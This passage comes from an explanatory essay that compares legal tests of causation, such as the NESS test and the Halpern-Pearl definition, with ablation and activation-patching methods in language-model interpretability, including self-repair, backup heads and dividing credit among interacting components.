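Now suppose the other fire burned the house down before the railway's fire arrived. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and cuts off another that would have produced it. Any sufficient set that needs the railway's fire must also include a house still standing when that fire arrives. The house had already burned down, so the railway's fire is not a cause.

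Wright complains that section 432(2) does not clearly distinguish duplication from preemption. If "sufficient" means that a fire would have been enough in the other's absence, the late fire counts as a cause of the house's destruction even though the house had already burned down. If it means that the fire was actually enough, the late fire is not a cause, but neither is the early one, because the section requires both forces to be sufficient.

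He made this complaint before the Institute adopted section 27, whose words "at the same time" deal with the late fire but not with another of his examples. Bob poisons Mary's tea, but Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. Suppose the poison would have killed her at the moment she died. Read literally, section 27 makes the poisoning a cause of her death, because it would have killed her at the same time if Dave had not fired. Under the NESS test, the poisoning is not a cause, because death by poisoning requires Mary to drink the tea.

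### Objections to the NESS test

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, doubt that the NESS test excludes preempted causes so neatly. They discuss a ship that cannot reach port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river, and a second collapsed bridge blocks it further upstream. Wright argues that the upstream bridge did not delay the ship, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the upstream blockage, the ship's position below it and the lack of any other route are enough, given the laws of nature, to guarantee that the ship will not arrive. The upstream collapse is a necessary part of that set, so it passes the test.

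Wright could answer that the conditions must be *causally* sufficient. A rapidly falling barometer may be a reliable sign of a storm without producing it, and the upstream blockage likewise guarantees the delay without producing it. But Fumerton and Kress point out that a definition of causation is circular if it relies on causal sufficiency. Wright accepted that he had to be more explicit, and in his 2001 article he required every step of the relevant causal process to have actually occurred. This excludes the upstream bridge, provided we already know what the steps are.

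Critics also object that the NESS test assumes a deterministic world. Suppose someone plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, and it explodes after five minutes. If the decay was truly random, no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, even though it passes the but-for test.

These problems are serious for a general definition of causation, but much less so for a researcher studying a network. A language model's input and weights normally determine its scores for the next token, even if a program then picks a token at random. The researcher also knows which components feed into which, and can check whether a signal reached the output. They can therefore use the recorded activations to check Wright's requirement that every step occurred.

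The order of the steps can still matter, as another group of cases shows. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co v Adams* (1928), a car rental company in Alabama had failed to discover or repair bad brakes, and the driver ran into a pedestrian without trying to brake. Neither working brakes nor an attempt to brake would have helped without the other. Neither failure was therefore a cause under the but-for test, but the court ruled out only the company's failure as a cause.

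Wright first explained this by arguing that failing to brake was enough for the accident whatever state the brakes were in. He concedes that this explanation could seemingly be reversed, with bad brakes being enough whatever the driver did, and he now relies on the order in which a braking system operates. The condition of the brakes matters only after someone presses the pedal. Nobody did, so the process failed before the bad brakes could have any effect. *McWilliams*, in which the steel erector would not have worn a safety belt, fits the same pattern.

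He contrasts this with a fire that two people could have prevented if each had turned off a separate switch, but neither did. The switches work independently, so neither failure comes before the other in the process, and both count as causes.

In both examples, correcting one failure changes nothing and correcting both prevents the harm, so trying every combination would not tell us which example we were looking at. The legal scholar David Fischer concluded that courts decide such cases on policy grounds. Wright's explanation fits the verdicts better than Fischer's conclusion suggests, but it requires knowing the mechanism as well as the results of changing its parts. A researcher with only a table of ablation results could not distinguish the corresponding cases in a model.

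### Causes that are neither necessary nor enough

Some causes would not even have been enough alone. In *Warren v Parkhurst*, a New York case that Wright discusses, 26 mill owners each put a small amount of sewage into a creek. No single discharge would have harmed the landowner downstream, and probably none was needed for the harm, but together they made his property useless. The court held that all the defendants had caused the injury.

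The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem during the pandemic, in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*. Many businesses had insurance against interruption from an infectious disease. Lords Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) held that most of the disease clauses covered only the effects of cases within a set distance, often 25 miles. But the government had imposed national restrictions in response to cases all over the country. A business could hardly show that the restrictions would not have happened without the cases nearby, or that those cases alone would have been enough to cause them.

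*The law of causation*, an online legal commentary, recounts an example the judges borrowed from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. No one person's effort was necessary, so under the but-for test nobody is responsible. The judges concluded that nothing in the concept of causation prevents an insured event from being a cause when it combines with many similar uninsured ones.

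The NESS test gives the same answer. Any thirteen of the twenty people are enough to move the bus, but twelve are not. Each person therefore belongs to a group of thirteen that would not be enough without them, so all twenty are causes.

The test can also handle unequal contributions. Suppose a house burns if it receives at least 4 units of heat, a railway's fire supplies 2, and another fire supplies 5. The railway's fire is neither necessary nor enough. Wright would describe the other fire as supplying "at least 2" units, and he denies that this is a verbal trick, since it is true of a fire that supplies 5. "At least 2" units are enough to burn the house with the railway's 2, but not without them. By the same method, though, a match dropped into a forest fire is a cause of everything the fire burns. That seems acceptable if it means only that the match contributed something. Owen's exception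 for a fire that merges into a much larger one would then concern responsibility rather than causation, as his exception for lightning does.

### Duplicates in a network

The simplest counterpart in a network is a pair of components whose activations, A1 and A2, determine an output that cannot exceed 1:

y = min(1, A1 + A2)

Suppose both activations are 1 on the original input. Their sum is 2, so y is 1. If we replace only A1 or only A2 with 0, the sum falls to 1 and y does not change. If we replace both, y falls to 0. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will therefore find no cause of the output, but a *joint ablation*, which changes several components at once, shows that the pair is responsible for all of it.

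The single ablation gives the right answer for an engineer who wants to delete A1, because the deletion does no harm. It is misleading only as an explanation of how the network produced this output. Similarly, whether the railway's fire burned the house is a different question from whether the owner is worse off because of it.

Whether two components are duplicates also depends on the baseline. If we replace A1 with −1 instead of 0, the sum is 0 and so is y, and A1 now appears to have caused the entire output. The same is true of the broken chain. Carol's wrong and Bob's are duplicative because we compare her load with the permitted 200 pounds. If we had removed her load altogether, the chain would have held.

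Even a joint ablation can miss the duplicates' effect if it replaces each component with its average. Suppose A1 and A2 are each 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, so each averages 0.5. Replacing both with their averages gives a sum of 1, and y is still 1. The ablation has removed all the information about this input from both components without changing the output. Finding no effect from a joint mean ablation therefore doesn't show that the components played no part.

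Sometimes the duplication comes from how the researcher measures the output. If two heads each contribute 2 to a total logit difference of 4, ablating either one leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the logit difference. Measuring the logit difference solves the problem here because the two effects add up. It would not help if a component inside the network had already reached its maximum, as y has in the example.

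### Removing and restoring

When two components duplicate each other, restoring one can reveal an effect that removing it misses. In the clean run, A1 and A2 are both 1. In a corrupted run on another input, A1, A2 and y are all 0. Inserting the clean value of either A1 or A2 into the corrupted run raises y from 0 to 1, so this experiment finds both causes.

The reverse happens when the output requires both components, as in y = A1 × A2. The table compares the two cases and adds a network version of the bus, with twenty components that are all on in the clean run and all off in the corrupted run.

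| How the output is produced | Remove one from the clean run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | y stays at 1 | y rises to 1 |
| Both components are needed | y falls to 0 | y stays at 0 |
| Any 13 of 20 components are enough | y stays at 1 | y stays at 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend running the experiment in both directions. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, agrees and extends the idea to cases without a matched pair of inputs. He suggests ablating a component when it is active and giving it a high activation when it is inactive. The component would count as a cause if the ablation weakens the behaviour or the high activation produces it.

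This would catch the components in the top two rows but miss those in the bottom row. It could also produce false positives if an artificially high activation switched on a hidden pathway.

Restoring a component can also mislead, even when the restored value is natural. Suppose a later component reads A2 only when A1 is 0. In the clean run A1 is 1, so nothing reads A2. If we restore A2 in the corrupted run, where A1 is 0, the later component reads it and y rises to 1. This shows that A2 would have been enough without A1, which is also the test in section 27. But treating A2 as a cause of y in the clean run would be the same mistake as treating the poisoned tea as a cause of Mary's death. To avoid it, we would have to check whether anything used A2 in the clean run.

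### What single ablations miss

Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. The neurons in one layer of a network all act at the same stage, and many probably have similar effects. Mueller cites evidence that pre-trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. For example, developers can often remove parts of them or train smaller copies without losing much performance. By contrast, two rocks rarely hit a bottle at the same instant, and Kohn notes that few modern courts apply *Anderson*, perhaps because forensic evidence seldom shows two causes to be simultaneous.

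He gives the example of a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two may be active together and have almost the same effect, so ablating either does little. More varied questions would help distinguish their effects, because some would contain only one kind of term. Testing a component on more than one sort of input is therefore useful, and it takes much less computation than ablating every possible pair.

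Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Ablating one component at a time would then miss the more redundant kinds more often, so the resulting account of the network would be biased as well as incomplete. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve this problem, because researchers commonly leave out every component whose effect falls below a set threshold.

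How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous duplication in a large language model. There were known cases of preemption, in which a backup component takes over after an ablation, and good evidence of redundancy in general. But he thought that when several components push a model towards the same answer, their effects usually add up. Each component then makes a measurable difference by itself, so single ablations can find it.

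One way to check is the interaction test that Kadu and colleagues proposed in 2026. It takes the effect of changing two components together and subtracts the sum of their separate effects. The result, T, is 0 if the effects add up. In the example, changing both A1 and A2 has an effect of −1, and changing either alone has no effect, so T is −1. Kadu and colleagues found small values of T in the name-completion circuit, which is consistent with Mueller's view. But those values come from two groups of heads that do different jobs, so they are weak evidence about how common duplicates are.

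### Searching over sets

The obvious remedy is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the group. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which a researcher could reasonably test, and 487,344 groups of three. In the bus example, we would have to remove eight people before the rest could no longer push the bus over the cliff, and there are about 3.8 trillion groups of eight heads.

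Preemption is easier to investigate because the active cause shows up in an ordinary ablation. A researcher can ablate it and then look for components that have become important. Mueller points out that duplicates provide no such starting point. As a compromise, he suggests a greedy search that builds a set by repeatedly adding the component with the largest effect. But in the min(1, A1 + A2) example, both components have zero effect at the first step, so the search has no basis for choosing either. Restoring components in the corrupted run would give it a better start. For the twenty components, neither ablating nor restoring shows any effect until the search has changed several of them.

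Under Stapleton's own legal test, as Wright describes it, we remove other factors one at a time until the result would still occur but would not occur without the factor in question. In the bus example, we could remove seven people and then test any of the remaining thirteen. Wright objects that this test also counts preempted causes, such as the poisoned tea, and that it misses a contributor too weak to be enough alone when the other cause is fully sufficient. In the heat example, removing the fire that supplies 5 units leaves only 2, so the house survives before we can test the railway's fire.

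A researcher can get around that last problem by turning a component down instead of off. If the activations are 5 and 2 and the output requires a total of 4, we can reduce the 5 to 2, and ablating the other component then changes the output. Wright's description of the larger fire as "at least 2" has the same effect, but the experiment requires the researcher to find an intermediate baseline.

Deleting components in sequence takes less compute, and García-Carrasco and colleagues used this method to shrink GPT-2 small. In the min(1, A1 + A2) example, we would ablate A1, see no change and delete it permanently. Ablating A2 would then reduce y to 0, so we would keep it. The smaller network works, but if we treated its remaining parts as a list of what produced the original output, we would leave out A1 only because we tested it first.

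## A cause with a backup behind it

The but-for test fails in cases of preemption, as it does in cases of duplication, although in preemption only one of the causes produces the harm. In a variant of Wright's example, Mary drinks the tea that Bob poisoned, but Dave shoots her dead a few minutes later, before the poison has any effect. Either the poison or the shot would have killed her without the other, so under the test neither man caused her death, although Dave plainly did and Bob did not.

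One way to rescue the test is to describe the death more exactly. If Dave had not fired, Mary would not have died at noon of a gunshot wound. Wright and Puppe object that such a description assumes the conclusion. Describing the harm as the death of a woman in a hat would likewise make Mary's hat a cause.

They would rather ask what happened, and they quote the American scholar Leon Green's complaint that imagining a different history takes "the eye off the ball". Under the NESS test, the poison is like the fire that arrived after the house had burned down, because Mary was already dead when it would have taken effect. A pathologist could supply the evidence by showing that the poison had not yet left her stomach. (The poison may still reduce what Dave has to pay, since Mary had so little time left, but that is a question about damages.)

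### The same outputs from different wiring

Now suppose a network contains a main component and a backup, with activations A1 and A2. Both are 1 on the original input. The backup's signal gets through only to the extent that the main component falls short, so what it passes on is

B = (1 − A1)A2

and the output is

y = A1 + B = A1 + (1 − A1)A2

y is 1 when A1 is 1, and equals A2 otherwise. So y is 1 unless both activations are 0, which makes it equal to "A1 or A2". As with duplicates, ablating either component alone leaves y unchanged, and ablating both reduces it to 0.

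The formula expands to A1 + A2 − A1A2, which stays the same if we swap A1 and A2. So no experiment that sets A1 and A2 and reads only y can show which component is the backup, even if it uses intermediate values. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the same expression as a continuous version of "or".

The difference is that B was 0 in the original run. *Freezing* means holding other components at their original activations while we ablate one. If we set A1 to 0 and freeze B at 0, y falls to 0, so the main component caused the output. If we set A2 to 0, y stays at 1. With duplicates, A2 already passes on its full signal of 1, so freezing A2 keeps y at 1 when we remove A1.

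| Experiment | y with duplicates | y with a main component and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A1 and freeze what A2 passes on | 1 | 0 |

This works only if we can find B and alter it separately. In a transformer, B can be the output of a backup head. The head may have access to the right name all along but write little of it to the residual stream until another head fails.

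### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built this kind of freezing into a general definition of causation, which Halpern revised in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). As Strobel and colleagues state the revised version, a set of variables X, with the values they actually had, caused an outcome if it meets these conditions:

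1. X had those values and the outcome occurred.
2. For some set of other variables W, the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken different values while W kept its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. In the network, the main component meets condition 2 when W contains B, and the backup does not meet it for any choice of W. In Mary's case, if we remove the shot but hold fixed that the poison had not taken effect, she survives, so the shot was a cause.

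*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) discusses the diagram that philosophers usually draw for such cases. A "neuron" C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. Another neuron, A, also fires and would have made E fire through B, but a signal from C blocks B. E would therefore still have fired if C had not, but if we keep B silent, as it actually was, E depends on C. These neurons are only parts of a diagram, but they are closer to a transformer than the poisoned tea is, because one signal blocks the other instead of arriving before it.

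The result is different for duplicates. Changing A1 alone never meets condition 2, because A2 was actually 1. Changing both does, so the pair is the cause. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under the revised definition. He proves that any part of such a cause is a cause by itself under the two earlier versions, so each duplicate would be a cause under them. The revised definition is useful here because it distinguishes duplicates from backups. Halpern says the best he can do is show that a definition is useful, and that he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right.

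Applying it takes more work than the small example suggests. We cannot freeze every other component, because that would hide any cause that acts through one of them. If A1 worked by switching on a later component, freezing that component would keep the output unchanged when we changed A1. We have to search for a suitable set to freeze, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of components. Strobel and colleagues, who look for the input features that caused a prediction, found all the minimal causes in problems with up to 28 true-or-false variables, with a limit of three minutes per problem. More than two-thirds of their test cases had more than one minimal cause. By comparison, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and their outputs are not true-or-false.

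Freezing can also create a state that the network never produces. In the example, B is never 0 when A1 is 0 and A2 is 1. Courts avoid imagining a poison that fails for no reason by looking at how Mary died. Researchers can sometimes look at what happened too, without changing anything in the network. If the output is the sum of the two contributions, and the recorded values are 1 from the main component and 0 from the backup, the output came from the main component. But this only covers direct contributions to the output, and much of a component's effect passes through later components.

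### When ordinary ablation misses the first cause

In the example, ordinary ablation reveals neither the active cause nor the backup. Mueller expects it to reveal the active cause in a case of preemption, so that a further search is needed only for the backup.

Removing the main component lowers y by 1 − A2, so the measured effect depends on the strength of the backup. If A2 is 0.6, y falls from 1 to 0.6. We find the main component, but we measure an effect of only 0.4 even though it supplied the whole output. If A2 is 1, we measure no effect. If the backup overcompensates, with A2 at 1.2, y rises and the main component appears to have reduced it. Mueller's expectation holds only when the backup partly compensates, and even then the effect may be too small to pass a researcher's threshold.

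He is right that the backup is hard to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this with the same formula in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. While A1 is 1, neither a small change in A2 nor its removal changes the output. The same would be true of a component with an activation of 1 and no connection to the output, so no score that we calculate for each component separately in the intact network can distinguish that component from A2.

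### Self-repair in language models

In *self-repair*, other components change their contribution after an ablation and partly restore the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues came across it in the name-completion circuit when they ablated the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying.

According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda followed in 2024 with the most systematic study, and concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing one large term shrinks the total, so the rescaling gives the remaining terms more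 weight. They traced another part to a few MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed.

Gong and colleagues measured how much backup heads can mask the effect of removing the main ones. On their sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three main name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

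Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the size of each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads. It then scores and ranks the candidates by how much that effect grew. In the example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1, while an unconnected component's effect stays at 0. A component whose effect is the same size in both conditions also scores 0, however large the effect is.

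The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other candidates with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score taken from the intact network reached 0.665. Ranking candidates by their effects after the removal, without subtracting their effects before it, gave 0.758. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The method's success therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much damage the removal did.

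The top of the ranking contains more false positives than one would expect from 0.941, because only 8 of the 141 candidates were known backups. Average precision, which penalises such errors, was 0.557, still far better than the 0.098 for the best score from the intact network.

Growth in effect cannot by itself establish preemption. A duplicate would get the same high score, because its effect also grows from 0 to 1 when we remove its partner. Freezing the backups gives better evidence. After removing the main heads, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their original outputs, which took away a further 0.57 of the logit difference. If the backups had been pure duplicates, already contributing fully, freezing them would have had no effect.

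With those backups frozen, removing the main heads therefore causes a loss of about 0.85, three times the 0.28 measured with ordinary ablation. When Gong and colleagues instead froze the eight heads at the top of their own ranking, the extra loss was 0.90, for a total of about 1.18. The choice of heads to freeze matters here as much as the choice of replacement value does in ordinary ablation.

They checked that normalisation had not produced the result by holding the rescaling at its original strength. The AUROC rose to 0.983, and the known backups kept about 80% of their growth. The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. The scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads with different functions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also requires someone to name the main components first, so it cannot find a main component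 that a perfect backup has hidden.

### A backup, or a brake coming off

Suppose a car's engine loses half its power and the car hardly slows down. A second motor may have started as a backup, or the driver may have been pressing the brake all along and eased off, in which case there was no backup.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair is a matter of brakes coming off. A single ablation cannot settle this, because it compares only two conditions, one with the signal and one without. The paper therefore changes the signal by degrees. It takes a pair of prompts with opposite answers and records the main component's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the partner prompt's activation minus the original's, the component's activation at dose λ is

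a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the original activation in place, −1 replaces it with the partner's, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. The film-review component outputs 6 on an enthusiastic review and 4 on a lukewarm one, so m = 5, Δ = −2 and a(λ) = 5 + λ. A dose of 0 gives the average, 5. Setting the output to zero takes a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 that reproduces its output on the lukewarm review.

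We can place every ordinary ablation on this *dose axis*, and the dose usually varies between pairs of prompts. In the name-completion task, replacing either of two main name movers with its average gave a typical dose of about 0. But the replacement fell outside the range between the two prompts' activations in 40% of pairs for one name mover and 8% for the other. Studies that use the same method may therefore apply quite different doses.

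The experiments then measure how a later unit r contributes at each dose. With the main component held at the chosen dose, they swap r's activation for the one it would have on the partner prompt and record how much the model's margin for the right answer falls. The paper reports that this contribution, E, follows an approximate straight line between −1 and +1, which it calls an affine law:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

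own_r is the contribution at the midpoint, and γ_r is how steeply the contribution depends on the main component's signal. If γ_r is negative, r contributes more as the signal weakens, and the paper calls it a *counterweight*. If γ_r is positive, r is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has a fitted line of about −0.33 − 0.73λ on true statements. It lowers the margin by 1.06 in the normal run (λ = 1) and by 0.33 at the midpoint (λ = 0), and raises it by 0.40 at λ = −1. The neuron therefore raises the margin only after a large enough disturbance, and most of the change comes from lowering the margin less.

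The main tests used four models judging statements true or false. One or two neurons in each carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later directions that those neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportions may not hold for networks in general, because the paper covered only directions whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

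The straight line is a fairly good approximation. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at two doses in between. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted those points better, and so did a curve, so the data do not establish that the relationship is linear. They are evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal drops below some threshold.

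In the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, the paper tested ten heads in layers after the main name movers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Wang and colleagues had classed five of the seven as backups. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known for copy suppression, which means lowering the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13.

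### What would decide between them

A straight line does not show that a component was opposing the signal before the ablation, because the backup in the example also gives one. If A2 is 1, it passes on B = 1 − A1. Let a dose of λ = +1 stand for A1 = 1 and λ = −1 for A1 = 0. Then B = 0.5 − 0.5λ, which fits the affine law with a negative slope. Yet B is 0 in the original run, so this "counterweight" was neither helping nor opposing the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes the directions it studied as inert or opposing in the unmodified models, and only the opposing ones were brakes.

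The deciding fact is therefore what the component was doing at +1, which we can check by removing it alone from the intact network. If it was dormant, the margin stays the same. If it was opposing the answer, the margin rises. If it was already helping and now helps more, a possibility both accounts tend to overlook, the margin falls.

The eight known backups in GPT-2 small seem to belong to this last group, at least as a whole. Their combined direct contribution already favoured the right name by 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed anything. That measure leaves out effects through later components, which the dose experiments include, so the two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, it is hard to describe a rise from 0.57 to 1.68 as the release of a brake, though that description fits the copy-suppression head well.

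Another useful test would be to make the main signal stronger than usual. A brake should counteract it more strongly, while a dormant backup that cannot go below zero should do nothing. The published doses run from +1 downwards, so they do not include this test. Strengthening the signal artificially could push the network into an unnatural state, but researchers could instead look for prompts on which the main component is naturally more active.

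Freezing a component at its original output would not help to tell whether the component starts contributing or stops opposing after the ablation. In both cases, freezing prevents the change, so the ablation does more damage.

### Repair across model sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of repair in the same models. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in the name-completion task and split up what happened to the logit difference:

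H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the loss observed in the output. R is the amount by which copy-suppression heads reduced their suppression, and N is the effect of normalisation. B is the net change in the contributions of all the other components, and is unrelated to the B in the earlier example.

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered a repair of 0.97 in the logit difference. The copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 by suppressing less, and the other components contributed 0.51, so neither mechanism accounts for the repair alone. In the normal run, the copy-suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by 0.41, so most of their suppression disappeared when the ten heads were removed.

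Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They aimed to remove about the same contribution from each. The last column of the table gives the loss when they froze both the copy-suppression heads and the other heads that had responded most.

| Model size | Contribution removed (D) | Eased suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Loss in output (H) | Loss with responding heads frozen |
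|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads that supply the answer slightly improved the result. This overcompensation in real networks contradicts Mueller's expectation. A researcher who relied on ordinary ablation would conclude that those heads did nothing useful, or even did harm. But with the responding heads frozen, the same removal worsens the 410M model's result by 0.73.

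The mechanism also varies between neighbouring model sizes. The 410M model recovered mainly because suppression eased, while the 1B model relied entirely on other components. This is hard to reconcile with a single explanation for all self-repair. However, B measures only how much the other components changed, so some of them may have been less obvious suppressors.

A separate experiment suggests that backups and copy-suppression heads respond to different things. Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if they react directly to the signal. The backups hardly changed, though they had responded when the retrieval heads were missing altogether, so they seem to react to wider changes in the computation. This doesn't rule out a standing connection, because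 a signal can also reach a head indirectly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports one head in GPT-2 small that was influenced largely through another head.

Freezing the heads does more than prevent the repair, because those heads also feed later components. At 2.8B, freezing raised the loss to 1.77, about twice the contribution that Gupta and colleagues had removed. At 1.4B, freezing slightly reduced how much the ablation removed, from 0.76 to 0.71.

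Larger models repaired less of the damage. At 12B, about two-thirds of the removed contribution was lost from the output, so ordinary ablation would at least have found these heads. One reason is that the 12B model had less suppression to release, at about 5% of its normal logit difference compared with 25% at 410M. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and then correct it, while large ones build it up more directly. This explanation is tentative because the overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with the whole vocabulary instead of with the wrong name. The responses of many heads may also partly cancel out in the larger models, but nobody has tested this.

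The trend matters to anyone who compresses models to make them cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues stored the retrieval heads' weights at lower precision and measured how much of the lost contribution reached the output. The share rose from 55% at 410M parameters to 91% at 12B, with some variation in between, and from 41% to 98% in another model family, OPT. The unfrozen result is the right one for this purpose, because the compressed model will repair itself in use. But a compression method may look harmless on a small model because of self-repair that a larger model lacks.

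## Dividing credit among causes that interact

Because of self-repair, a component's measured effect depends on what other components do. When components interact in this or any other way, the effects of ablating them separately may not add up to the effect of ablating them together. Attributing a share of the output to each component then requires a rule for dividing the total.

The simplest cases are the two small networks described earlier, one whose output y needs both components and one in which either is enough. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the same two cases with a forest fire, which needs both lightning and a dropped match if the wood is wet but only one of them if it is dry. With a baseline of 0, ablating both components lowers y from 1 to 0 in either network, so the total effect to divide is 1.

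| How the output is produced | Single ablation | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components are needed | 1 each (total 2) | 1/2 each (total 1) | 1 each (total 2) |
| Either component is enough | 0 each (total 0) | 1/2 each (total 1) | 1/2 each (total 1) |

When both components are needed, removing either one takes y to 0, so single ablations assign 100% of the effect to each, or 200% in total. They assign none of the effect when either component is enough, because removing just one then leaves y unchanged.

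The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, averages a component's effect over every order in which we could remove the components. With two components, each goes first in one order and second in the other. If both are needed, the first removal takes y from 1 to 0 and the second changes nothing. If either is enough, only the second removal lowers y. Each component's average effect is therefore 1/2 in both cases.

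*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If both components are needed, the outcome already depends on each, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If either is enough on its own, we have to remove one before the outcome depends on the other, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

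These degrees measure how close each cause is to being decisive, not its share of the credit, so they need not total 1 as they do in the bottom row. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6, and the eleven degrees total almost 2. When twenty people push a bus and thirteen are enough, each has a degree of 1/8 but a Shapley value of 1/20. Degrees are useful for judging how many failures a system can survive. If three parts can each do the same job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them.

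### The interaction inside activation patching

In a real network, a component interacts with everything that reaches the later layers by other routes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how this enters the results of activation patching. They consider four runs, in which the component and the rest of the network each carry activations from either the original input (o) or its partner (p). In Y(o, p), the rest of the network is on the original input and the component has its activation from the partner. Then

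removal effect = Y(o, o) − Y(o, p)

restoration effect = Y(p, o) − Y(p, p)

interaction = Y(o, o) − Y(o, p) − Y(p, o) + Y(p, p)

The removal effect therefore equals the restoration effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these three quantities the natural indirect effect (NIE), the pure indirect effect (PIE) and INT. The interaction has the same form as the test that Kadu and colleagues proposed for two heads, with the rest of the network in place of the second head. In our two small networks, the interaction is 1 − 0 = 1 when both components are needed and 0 − 1 = −1 when either is enough.

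Researchers usually report the removal effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that people read it as the component's own contribution, although it includes the interaction. Their objection is fair, but calling the restoration effect "pure" isn't entirely accurate either. We measure it with the rest of the network on the partner input, so it also depends on what the other components are doing.

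They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's activation between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in what bypasses it. Then

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C

where C is the greatest curvature of the output over the states between the four runs. Curvature means how quickly the effect of a small change itself changes. If the later layers respond along a straight line, C is 0 and there is no interaction. Otherwise the limit rises with the distance between the original and replacement activations. A distant replacement may still interact very little, because the formula gives only a maximum. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads in the name-completion circuit gradually towards their replacements, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

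They then ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B by removal and by restoration. The two rankings almost matched on a grammar task whose paired sentences differ by one word (rank correlation 0.989). On name completion in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the partner sentence swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the partner sentence had three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' original study.

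The table shows the effects that explain that low figure, in units of the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs and rounded. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
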